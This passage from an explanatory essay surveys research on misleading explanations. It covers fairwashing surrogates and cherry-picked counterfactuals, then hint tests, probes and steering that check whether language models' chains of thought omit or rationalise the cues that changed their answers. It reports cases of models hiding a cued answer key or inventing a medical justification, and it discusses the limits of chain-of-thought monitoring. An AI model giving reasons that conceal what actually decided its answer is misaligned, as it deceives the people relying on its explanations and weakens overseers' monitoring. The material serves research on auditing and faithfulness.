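They then ran an auditing program that ranks features by their influence on a model. Gender ranked second in the black box that predicted income but last in its surrogate. For reoffending, race ranked fifth in the black box and thirteenth in the surrogate. An auditor who examined only the surrogates would have learned little about the models that made the decisions.

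The result for reoffending is less alarming than it looks, because the surrogate contradicted the black box in a quarter of cases. Many people in the group could therefore have applied the published rules to themselves and found that the rules didn't match the decision they received. On the income data, about one person in eleven would have found a mismatch. The surrogates also tended to match a slightly smaller share of decisions for people outside the group they were fitted to, so an explanation could become less convincing as more people joined a complaint.

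A company that answers each complaint separately doesn't have this problem. Aïvodji and colleagues also looked for individual explanations for 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected. For each woman, they found a list of rules that agreed with her result and showed no difference between men and women among the people most similar to her. For rejected black defendants, the best explanation was always at most half as unfair as the black box. None of these people could have found a contradiction by checking the explanation against their own case.

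The measure of unfairness has limits too. A gap between two groups doesn't prove that a model used gender or race, because the groups may also differ in features the model is allowed to use. The size of the gap also depends on which people the researchers sample. On a different sample, the same two black boxes scored 0.18 and 0.13 instead of 0.13 and 0.17.

A flattering surrogate also does not prove that anyone lied. An analyst might fit several surrogates, choose the one that seems clearest, and never check how it affects the gap between men and women. This sincere error could produce the same explanation that a dishonest company had chosen on purpose.

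### When the explainer has something to lose

A company may not need a specially chosen surrogate. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that ordinary explanation methods leave it enough freedom to find an explanation nobody can dispute. In what they call a cooperative setting, the people who give and receive an explanation want the same thing, as when developers look for faults in their own model. In an adversarial setting, their interests conflict. A bank that has refused someone a loan, for example, has little reason to reveal anything she could use to challenge the refusal.

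According to Bordt and colleagues, people want explanations in order to decide whether to trust a system, to contest a decision or to do better next time, and the European rules the researchers examined have similar aims. An explanation serves these aims only if it is true, but the researchers argue that a complicated model has no single true explanation to check it against. The bank chooses the model, the explanation method and its settings, and often the group of people with whom the method compares the applicant. It can make a defensible choice each time and still influence the result.

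Researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in the German Credit data. When two types of model gave a typical person the same result, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. On a breast cancer data set, the researchers found it hard to tell the SHAP explanations of a 96% accurate model from those of a model trained on random labels.

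People who deal with each other repeatedly can trust each other's explanations without being able to verify each one, because someone who is caught giving bad explanations loses credibility. A loan applicant usually receives one letter of explanation and has no way to test it, so the bank risks little by misleading her.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an independent examiner must be able to run a model on cases of her own choosing to check that an explanation has anything to do with it. But then she can test the model for discrimination directly, so they conclude that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless." Le Merrer and Tredan's experiment supports this point, because they found incoherent pairs from the decisions alone, without using any explanations.

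This is a strong argument against relying on the bank's explanation, but the claim that no true reason exists goes too far. As the example of the two lending rules showed, there may be no correct answer to whether age or credit history contributed more to a refusal. But there is a correct answer to whether the bank would have accepted the same applicant at 40, and an examiner can find it by running the model. The examiner can therefore disprove a false claim that age made no difference, whereas the claim that credit history was the main factor is much vaguer, which protects the bank from being proved wrong.

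The legal part of their argument is also out of date. They read a draft of the EU's AI Act as creating no general duty to explain decisions, but the final Act includes a right to an explanation in Article 86. The organisation that made the decision still writes the explanation, so the conflict of interest remains.

### What a biased copy gets wrong

If the auditor receives a surrogate, she can compare it with the decisions people actually received. In *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues worked out what such a comparison can prove, and found that even an honest surrogate usually makes an unfair model look somewhat fairer than it is.

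Suppose a bank accepts 50% of younger applicants and 30% of older ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. An honest surrogate imitates the bank imperfectly but equally well for both groups. It accepts 90% of the people the bank accepted and, by mistake, 10% of those the bank refused. It therefore accepts 50% of younger applicants and 34% of older ones, which reduces the gap to 16 points. In general, if $T$ is the share of the bank's acceptances that the surrogate also accepts, and $F$ is the share of the bank's refusals that it wrongly accepts, then

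$$\text{gap in the surrogate} = (T - F) \times \text{gap in the bank's decisions}$$

The two gaps are equal only if the surrogate makes no mistakes. So if an auditor finds that a surrogate looks fairer than the bank's decisions, that does not show that anyone meant to deceive her.

Now suppose another surrogate accepts 40% of both groups, which removes the gap. To do this, it needs to be wrong about only 10 of every 100 applicants in each group. It matches 90% of the bank's decisions, the same share as the honest surrogate, so fidelity can't be used to tell them apart. But it errs by refusing younger people whom the bank accepted and accepting older people whom the bank refused, while the honest surrogate makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate in each group.

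Shamsabadi and colleagues built a detection test on this difference. It compares how often a surrogate makes each kind of mistake in the two groups and raises an alarm if the rates differ by more than a set threshold. The auditor needs to see only the black box's decisions. They tried the test with four types of black box, two types of surrogate and three datasets. As the surrogates concealed more of the gap, their mistake rates differed more between the two groups. In one case on the Florida data, a surrogate that halved the gap quadrupled the test's measure of this difference.

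They also asked how well a company that knew about the test could evade it, and the answer depended on the threshold. For one black box with a gap of 0.214, a surrogate with no gap at all could escape detection when the threshold was 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest-looking surrogate that escaped still showed a gap of 0.107. The researchers describe their test as robust based on such results, but the company could still have hidden half of the gap at the lower threshold. Lowering the threshold further would make concealment harder but would also raise more false alarms about honest surrogates.

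An auditor who can run this test already has a list of decisions and knows each person's group, so she could calculate the bank's gap without any surrogate. The test adds evidence that the explanation is misleading, which matters if she wants to know whether the company tried to deceive her. The list may also be a poor sample, because people who got their loans have little reason to complain.

### A true explanation chosen to mislead

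A company can also mislead people with a true explanation. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. He tells her she would have been accepted if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and receives the loan. But Bob also knew that the model would have accepted her at once if she had been a man, and he chose the other explanation to hide this.

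Alice tested the explanation in a way most people would consider fair, and it passed. Hinns and colleagues judge Bob by the standard he claimed to follow. By their definition, a provider cherry-picks if he gives an explanation when a better one was available by his own criterion. Bob had said that he preferred explanations that changed as few features as possible, and the one about gender changed only one.

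A bank could avoid this accusation by openly adopting a criterion that bars any mention of age. It would hide just as much in its letters, but they would not be cherry-picked in this sense. Hinns and colleagues assume the criterion is sound and do not settle how to judge whether it is fair.

They then examined how much an auditor could detect, using census data and a provider who secretly avoided any explanation that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. In the case most favourable to the auditor, she had the model, the program that generated the explanations and the stated criterion, so she could repeat the whole process. When the provider claimed to choose the smallest overall change, she could catch him because some of his explanations were not the smallest available. When he claimed to change the fewest features, she found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but eight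 of the first 100 cases had a better explanation available.

An auditor who repeats the process can't discover what the provider left out of his account of it. The provider might have looked at the possible explanations first, picked the one he liked, and then announced a reasonable criterion that favoured it. Hinns and colleagues ranked five possible explanations in one example, and one that did not change gender came third by number of features changed but first by a standard measure of distance. An auditor who learned of the criterion only afterwards couldn't tell whether the provider had chosen the criterion or the explanation first.

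An auditor's task becomes harder if she has only part of the process. Many programs for finding counterfactuals use randomness, so their answers depend on a starting number called a seed. Hinns and colleagues used many different seeds to compare explanations that could change any feature with explanations that avoided the sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted search gave better explanations, changing fewer features on average, even though it had fewer options. An auditor who doesn't know the seed therefore can't tell deliberate selection from luck based on the quality of the explanations.

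An auditor who sees only the explanations can't tell whether they are false unless she knows something about the model or the explanation method, because some combination of the two could have produced whatever she sees. She may do better if she knows that the lender uses a very simple model, such as a traditional scorecard, because a simple model can't produce every pattern of explanations.

Hinns and colleagues conclude that auditors should put less effort into detecting selection afterwards and more into making providers commit to a procedure in advance. Committing to criteria in advance also helped in the experiments on hiring a police chief.

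### Testing an explanation against real people

LIME and SHAP list the features that mattered most to a model's decision, which they estimate by testing the model on artificial files. Many of these files don't resemble any real person's. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that both methods could produce innocent-looking explanations for a model that discriminated against real people, because the model behaved differently on the artificial files.

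*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called AXE for exposing false explanations. A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well but may work differently inside. AXE uses only real cases. It takes the features that an explanation calls most important, finds the people who are most similar on those features, and checks whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision about the person in question. If a bank claims that credit history decided a case, people with similar credit histories should mostly have had the same result. If their results vary but the results of people of a similar age do not, the claim gets a low score.

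Rawal and colleagues report that AXE detected this kind of manipulation every time. That is a good result against a known trick, but it doesn't show how well AXE would work against a company that had prepared for it. AXE also measures how well features predict a decision, and a feature can predict a decision without having caused it. The black box described earlier refused everyone over 65 and ignored employment status. Retirement alone correctly predicted 98% of its decisions, so AXE would score retirement, the false explanation, only slightly below age, the true one. The artificial files that make LIME and SHAP easy to fool also let an examiner separate two features that nearly always go together.

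An auditor can use AXE, look for incoherent pairs or compare a surrogate's mistakes only if she has the model's decisions about many people. A single applicant has only her own decision. To help such applicants, Le Merrer and Tredan suggest that researchers look for cryptographic ways to prove that an explanation matches the system behind it.

### Has anyone been caught?

In 2018, Athanasios Andreou and colleagues found that the explanations behind Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" button were incomplete and sometimes misleading. According to Le Merrer and Tredan, Andreou's team conjectured that a dishonest company could use such gaps to hide its true reasons. The team did not show that Facebook had done so, and an explanation can be incomplete because someone wanted to keep it short.

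The experiments on fairwashing and cherry-picking don't provide a real case of deliberate deception either, because Aïvodji, Shamsabadi, Hinns and their colleagues trained their own models on public data and played the dishonest company themselves. They showed that the deception is possible and often hard to detect, but not how often companies attempt it. A shortage of known cases would not show that it is rare, since outsiders can't report a deception they haven't detected.

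Even an auditor with full access to a model would struggle to prove from its behaviour that an analyst meant to mislead, because honest and dishonest choices of method can produce the same explanation. Evidence of intent is more likely to come from what people wrote while they were choosing, such as the prosecution's notes in Timothy Foster's case and the emails about the census.

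## Do language models mention what changed their answers?

A language model can explain itself without a separate program such as LIME or SHAP. A bank could use a model to assess loan applications and send each applicant the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. To test whether this reasoning omits what changed the answer, researchers introduce an influence and check whether the text mentions it. Nisbett and Wilson did much the same with people, but they couldn't test the same shopper with and without the influence, as researchers can with a model.

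In a hint test, the researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer. She asks it again with an added cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, she checks whether the model's chain of thought mentions the professor. She excludes questions where the answer stayed the same or changed to some other option, because nothing suggests that the cue worked. Her result is the share of the remaining cases in which the chain of thought mentions the cue.

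In an invented example, she asks 1,000 questions and 200 answers change to the option in the cue. If the reasoning mentions the cue in 50 of those 200 cases, the rate is 25%, since the other 800 questions don't count.

Some of the 200 answers might have moved anyway. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently on a second try. If the cue had no effect, the reasoning had no influence to report. With four options, an answer that changes can move to the cued option or to either of two others. Suppose 80 answers moved to one of those two, or about 40 to each. If chance would have sent 40 answers to the cued option as well, the cue accounts for only 160 of the 200 changes. Assuming that the reasoning never mentions a cue that had no effect, the corrected rate is

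$$\frac{50}{200-40} \approx 31\%$$

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have used a correction for chance that treats every option as equally likely. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that this correction can be too small, because a model may rule out one or two options and guess among the rest. The problem is worse when the cue names the correct answer, since a model that slipped the first time may get the question right the second time without help. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 difficult science questions twice, with no cue either time. The model got 52 wrong on the first attempt and 16 of those right on the second. If the researchers had added a cue before the second attempt, they might have counted all 16 as cases in which the cue changed the answer.

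### The first results

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led them to a wrong answer, they still wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a forum post that criticises how people use such results, accepts that this result rules out the simplest picture, in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

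Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of cue. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young notes in *Lie to Me* (2026) that the chains of thought that omitted the cue in Chen's study tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. The models therefore probably didn't leave it out to save space.

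James Chua and Owain Evans compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). The reasoning models mentioned cues much more often, even after the researchers allowed for false positives. Barez and colleagues give the rates as 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company.

### Twelve open-weight models

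Chen and colleagues had tested only two models. In *Lie to Me*, Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which others can download and run. He used 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from a broad range of academic subjects and 198 from graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a cue and once with each of six cues, for a total of 41,832 runs. All six cues for a question pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer.

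Five of the cues added text to the question, and these changed 10,276 answers. Young used two automatic judges to assess the reasoning in those cases. For the first, he asked Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, whether the answer depended on the cue. The second judge first searched for set phrases, such as "the professor suggested", and counted any match as a mention. If it found none, three other language models decided by majority vote.

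| What the cue claimed about the wrong answer | Changed answers | Rate with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Rate with phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag listed it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expected it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
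| Unauthorised access to the answer key had revealed it | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Two of the newest models, Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5, scored 68.3% and 73.1%. Young ran the tests between 25 February and 10 March 2026. A model's size barely predicted its rate. The newer DeepSeek and Qwen models had higher rates than the older ones from the same developers, and Young suggests that training matters more than size. But his evidence is one comparison in each family, and he didn't vary the training himself.

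Models were least likely to mention a cue when it cited an expert or the model's own earlier answer. Young suggests that deferring to someone else conflicts with how developers train models to reason, while training may encourage them to point out stolen answers and attempts to game a grader. He didn't test this explanation, and chance may explain part of the difference.

His sixth cue, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed 186 answers in 5,976 runs. Chance would therefore have moved at most roughly 186 answers to the cued option. If 186 of the changes for every other cue were also due to chance, they would make up 6% of the changes for the stolen answer key but 29% for the earlier conversation. Leaving them out would raise the lowest rate in the table from 35.5% to about 50%, though the cues would stay in the same order.

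How often a model mentions a hint may also depend on whether the hint helps. Young cites a study by Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test that uses only hints toward wrong answers, as Young's did, could therefore overstate how often models mention helpful hints.

### What counts as a mention?

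In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), the two judges read the same texts and disagreed most about the professor cue. In 883 of the 2,034 cases with that cue, only the phrase search and panel gave the model credit, while in two cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did. They disagreed because the reasoning almost always mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 often decided that the answer didn't depend on the professor's opinion.

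A model might note in its chain of thought that a professor favours C, then argue for C from the subject matter alone. This mentions the professor's view without admitting that it changed the answer. Even if the model went on to claim, falsely, that the view had made no difference, a test that counts mentions would give it full marks. A stricter judge has to infer from the text whether the model relied on the cue, and it may get this wrong. Young compared the two judges with each other, not with human readers, so his figures can't show which was more accurate.

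The choice of judge also affects how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first out of 12 with the phrase search and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. The larger of two OLMo models scored higher than the smaller with Claude Sonnet 4 (81.0% to 56.9%) but lower with the phrase search and panel (71.9% to 80.2%). These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Lie to Me* that the rankings stay stable whichever judge is used.

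Published estimates of how often DeepSeek-R1 mentions what changed its answer include 39% from Chen and colleagues, 59% from Chua and Evans, and both 74.8% and 94.8% from Young. Chen's team and Young both used a version of Claude Sonnet as a judge, but Young's cues were more explicit, and the company that ran DeepSeek-R1 for him may have been using a newer version of the model. METR also found that the rate was sensitive to small changes in how it presented a clue. Comparing two models is therefore more informative when their rates come from the same study, though the result may still depend on the judge.

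### Reasoning that doesn't reach the answer

The person asking may see only the final answer and not the chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two texts separately for words connected with each cue. The search covered 10,506 changed answers from the same 12 models and all six cues, with cases selected by slightly different rules. Such words appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the chain of thought in 55.4%, only in the final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

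These figures probably overstate how much the final answers left out. Young's keywords included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in reasoning unrelated to a cue. The chains of thought were usually far longer than the answers, so they were more likely to contain such a word by chance. Young calls the method conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it can also count a keyword as a mention of the cue when it isn't one.

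The instructions also told the models to select exactly one answer, and many final answers were a single letter. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did not mention a cue in any of its 819 final answers, but a one-letter answer gives no reasons. At the other extreme, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the cue in its chain of thought but not in its final answer in 19.6% of cases.

Young also read more than 60 cases closely and found three patterns. In the most common, the model answered with only a single letter. On an anatomy question, for example, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was correct, noted that the supposed answer key gave C, chose C, and then answered just "C". In the second pattern, the answer described its source vaguely. The same model justified one answer by referring to "the given information", although the prompt had said that this information came from unauthorised access.

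The third pattern is closest to the bank's misleading letter. A question about diabetes and urinary catheters came with a cue for option D. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought included the point that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported option B. Its final answer was D, justified by an argument that appeared nowhere in the chain of thought: diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to clog a catheter.

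Answering with only a letter is an omission, since it makes no claim about why the model chose that answer. The argument about dilute urine is a rationalisation, because it gives a medical reason for D when the model chose D because of the cue. A doctor who checked the medicine would be checking reasoning that hadn't decided the answer. Young doesn't say how often rationalisations occurred, so the 55.4% can't be used as a rate of false explanations.

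It is also hard to tell whether any of this counts as lying. If a loan officer's private notes said "too old" and her letter said "short credit history", a court would have good evidence of a pretext. A chain of thought is weaker evidence than private notes because, as Young acknowledges, it is also text the model generates and may be inaccurate. He found one passage in which GPT-OSS-120B's chain of thought included a plan not to state in the answer that "D is false", to avoid confusion, and he treats this as direct evidence of active suppression. The passage does show a planned omission, but the plan was to leave out a doubt about the answer, not the cue.

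### Is leaving out the cue unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone has verified it by other means. They say a faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the answer. They break this into four requirements. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would affect the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning. The reasoning must include every critical cause. It should also follow proper standards such as logic, although they relax this requirement because a model may really have reasoned badly.

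Reasoning that omits a cue fails the third requirement if the cue changed the answer. Reasoning can also fail without a cue. In one example, a model works out that the longest side of a triangle is 16, when it should be 13, and later adds 13 to the other sides without correcting the mistake. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's. A careful reader could spot the false step without running a test.

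Barez and colleagues think many researchers ignore these problems. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 217 relied on the chain of thought as an account of how the model worked. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did. An earlier version of their paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), gave the overall count as 244.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests misclassify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Like Mattioli and colleagues, they argue that any readable account of a model has to be selective. They ran hint tests on three small models, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention the cue. They then replaced each of these chains of thought with three dots. In many of their tests this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed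 60%. Where the answer changed, the chain of thought had helped to produce it despite omitting the cue.

This shows that reasoning can leave out a cue and still affect the answer. That is less reassuring for someone who needs to know what influenced the decision. For example, an employer may change the criterion for a job to suit the man he prefers, and then really choose by the new criterion, but his explanation still leaves out why he adopted it.

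Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a model would mention the cue if given more attempts. They generated 128 chains of thought for each question and calculated the probability that at least one in a given number would mention it. With the professor cue, this probability reached almost 90% for one model with 16 chains of thought, but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference with the other two kinds of cue. The researchers take the increase as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from limited space.

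But repeated attempts will eventually turn up even a rare event. If every chain of thought had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

$$1-(1-0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

A person who read just one of those texts would still have only a 13% chance of seeing the professor mentioned. The experiment increased the number of texts, not their length, so it doesn't directly test whether a lack of space caused the omissions.

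METR questions whether complete explanations are the right goal. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for work the model can't do in one step. A model can take in a clue such as "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the clue to appear in the scratchpad. A clue that requires a calculation is more likely to appear there, because the model has to do the working somewhere.

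To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to mathematics problems whose whole-number answers are almost impossible to guess. It kept only problems that a model had failed all ten times, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. When a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the chain of thought nearly always showed the main steps of working out the clue or mentioned that there was one. METR found only three plausible exceptions in 21,272 runs.

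A text can meet this standard and still contain false statements. Under one set of instructions, the models had to write like a caveman and get their answers from the trees and stars. In one chain of thought, the model calculated the remainder when 56,892 is divided by 100, then wrote that it had found the result, 92, by counting stars. The text shows the calculation correctly, but its account of where the number came from is a lie, or at least role-play. A reader could use the text to learn what the model had calculated, but would be misled by taking the stated reason literally.

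METR then showed the chains of thought, without the clues, to another language model. This detector correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that hadn't. However, the runs with clues involved problems the model being tested couldn't solve, while those without clues involved problems it sometimes could. The detector may therefore have been responding partly to the lack of a real solution. METR acknowledges that the two groups of prompts differed. METR also had to instruct the models firmly to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them.

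The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. METR agrees that nobody should take a chain of thought at face value. Barez and colleagues recommended in 2026 that people keep using chains of thought for monitoring, but not treat them as sufficient evidence of how a model works. The two sides still disagree, mainly about which omissions matter, and the answer depends on what the reader wants to know.

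Another objection is that people also give reasons that don't match what influenced them, so it may be unfair to demand more of a machine. Barez and colleagues answer that investigators can check people's accounts of important matters against documents and other evidence. They add that training can teach a model to hide its aims, and that researchers can examine a model's internal activity in a way they can't examine a person's thoughts.

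In its conclusions, METR warns that a chain of thought may reveal nothing when the behaviour is simple, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a résumé. This could also happen with the 67-year-old loan applicant. Her age is a single number on a form, so a language model could count it against her without any written working, and its chain of thought might mention only her short credit history. The bank could check for this with a hint test that uses her age as the cue, repeated several times to allow for chance.

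## Do language models decide before they give their reasons?

The forgetful loan officer decides on Tuesday and writes her letter on Friday. A language model could similarly settle on an answer while it processes the question, then write reasoning to support it in the same reply. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether this happened, because the reasoning comes before the answer either way. Researchers therefore study the model's internal activity.

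For each word or part of a word, a language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from these activations, such as the answer the model will give later. To train one, a researcher records the activations just before the model starts its reasoning, along with its final answer, for several hundred questions. She then tests whether the probe can predict the model's answers to new questions.

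If every answer is yes or no, she can average the activations for the questions the model went on to answer with "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The result $w$ is a direction that leads from a typical "no" to a typical "yes". The probe scores a new question by how closely the model's activations on it point that way. Researchers often report a probe's success as an AUC, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random "yes" case than to a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

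A good probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but the model may not use that information, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out. Researchers can test whether it does by altering the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, and seeing what changes. With the probe above, they would add a multiple of $w$ to push the model towards "yes", or subtract it to push it towards "no".

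Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model started the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit", the word that would end it. When the researchers suppressed this concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added the concept "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but didn't rhyme. The model had evidently planned the last word and then written a line that led to it.

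### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the same pattern in answers to questions. They used five small models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The models had to spot anachronisms (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima) and judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. For each model and task, the researchers trained a probe on 500 questions and tested it on another 500.

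They also took 50 correct answers from each model on each task and tampered with the reasoning. In one version they replaced it with three dots, and in the other they made small edits so that it pointed to the opposite answer. The table gives the average gain in accuracy from reasoning and, for every other measure, the range across the five models.

| Task | Gain in accuracy from reasoning | Probe AUC before reasoning | Answers changed when reasoning was removed | Answers changed when reasoning was made misleading |
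|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logic | 9.7 points | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social judgement | −0.2 points | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 9.4 points | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

On the social questions, reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy, the probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly, and the models nearly always gave the same answer without their reasoning. The models had probably decided on these answers before writing anything. The smallest Qwen model got only 67% of the anachronism questions right after reasoning, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988, so the probe must have predicted most of the mistakes too, rather than simply tracking the correct answers.

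The removal test probably understates how much the reasoning mattered. A model that guesses when its reasoning is removed will still repeat its original "yes" or "no" about half the time. If 20% of answers change, the model may have needed its reasoning for about 40% of all its answers.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models away from answers they had got right. As a control, they pushed the activations equally hard in random directions. Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than random pushes did for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models. Random pushes also changed a fair number of answers, as expected if disrupted models start to guess.

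Steering sometimes changed the reasoning as well. One model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi taking a free throw. When the researchers steered it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, although the false statement is about Messi, not the model's own reasons. In other cases, the model stated the facts correctly but gave an answer that contradicted them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on the stall, then answered that "limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

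But most of the steered reasoning was bad. The researchers had another language model, GPT-5-mini, classify the texts. In a random sample of 200, it found 47 with false statements that supported the new answer, 40 with true statements that didn't support it, and 108 with both faults. It classified the other five as sound, which must be a mistake because the answers were wrong. If the steered model fluently defended whatever answer it was given, far more of the texts would have had only the first fault.

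The researchers also steered the model at every word, including the final answer. They acknowledge that part of the effect may come from pushing the model to write "yes" at the end, rather than from changing an earlier decision. Stopping the steering just before the answer would help separate these two explanations, but they left that for later work.

### Reasoning models

The five models had no special training in reasoning. Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The probes did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes did. The researchers suggest that a reasoning model works out most of its answer while it writes, because its training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers.

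Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did find early decisions in reasoning models, but about a different kind of choice, namely whether to call a tool (an outside program such as a search engine). A probe could predict this decision with high confidence before the reasoning, in some cases before its first word. Steering changed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. When the decision changed, the model's reasoning often justified the new one.

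These results are compatible. Whether to look something up may be obvious from the question, while the answer to a logic puzzle usually isn't. The wide range also makes it hard to generalize about reasoning models. At 7%, steering along the decision direction had little effect on what the model did.

### Was the reasoning idle?

Being able to predict a model's answer early doesn't prove that the model has already decided. A colleague who has worked with a loan officer for years might read a file before she opens it and correctly predict that she will refuse the loan. She could still reach her decision by thinking about the file. A probe may likewise predict the answer by detecting facts about the question that make that answer likely.

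Even if a model settles on an answer before explaining it, it may have good reasons for the answer, and the explanation may state them accurately. For example, it could recognise at once that there were no iPhones in 1945 and then give that as its reason. The forgetful officer's letter is false because she misremembered, and the delay only made that easier.

The model may also revise its first answer. In the anachronism task, misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers for every model, although removing the reasoning changed few. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models formed an answer early but could still abandon it. On the sport questions, reasoning raised accuracy by about nine points on average, even though the probes predicted most answers in advance.

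The results differ on harder questions. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports tests of two of the same Qwen models on 200 arithmetic word problems. The researchers stopped the models after each reasoning step and asked for a final answer. The models could rarely give the right answer early (less than 5% of the time on the paper's measure), and their accuracy rose gradually as they completed more steps. Apparently, the same model can decide its answer to a simple question before it writes anything, but use its written reasoning to work out a difficult one.

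The experiments also showed that a model given a finished chain of thought mostly copies the answer stated there, without going through the steps again. So if a researcher alters a step and the answer stays the same, they may wrongly conclude that the step did nothing, even though it may have been essential when the model first wrote it.

Probes can mislead in the middle of the reasoning too. If a model is about to write "it could be B", a probe of its activations may identify B even though the model will end up choosing D. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates the option a model is about to name from its final answer. Before the reasoning began, the study's probe identified the final answer 17.8% of the time, no better than chance (18.0%). According to the paper, a failed probe doesn't prove the reasoning was necessary, because the activations might contain the answer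 in a form the probe can't detect.

### Detecting a hidden influence

An early decision is more worrying when something improper caused it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) combined probes with hint tests. They tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on questions about general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense. They called a model's reasoning motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway.

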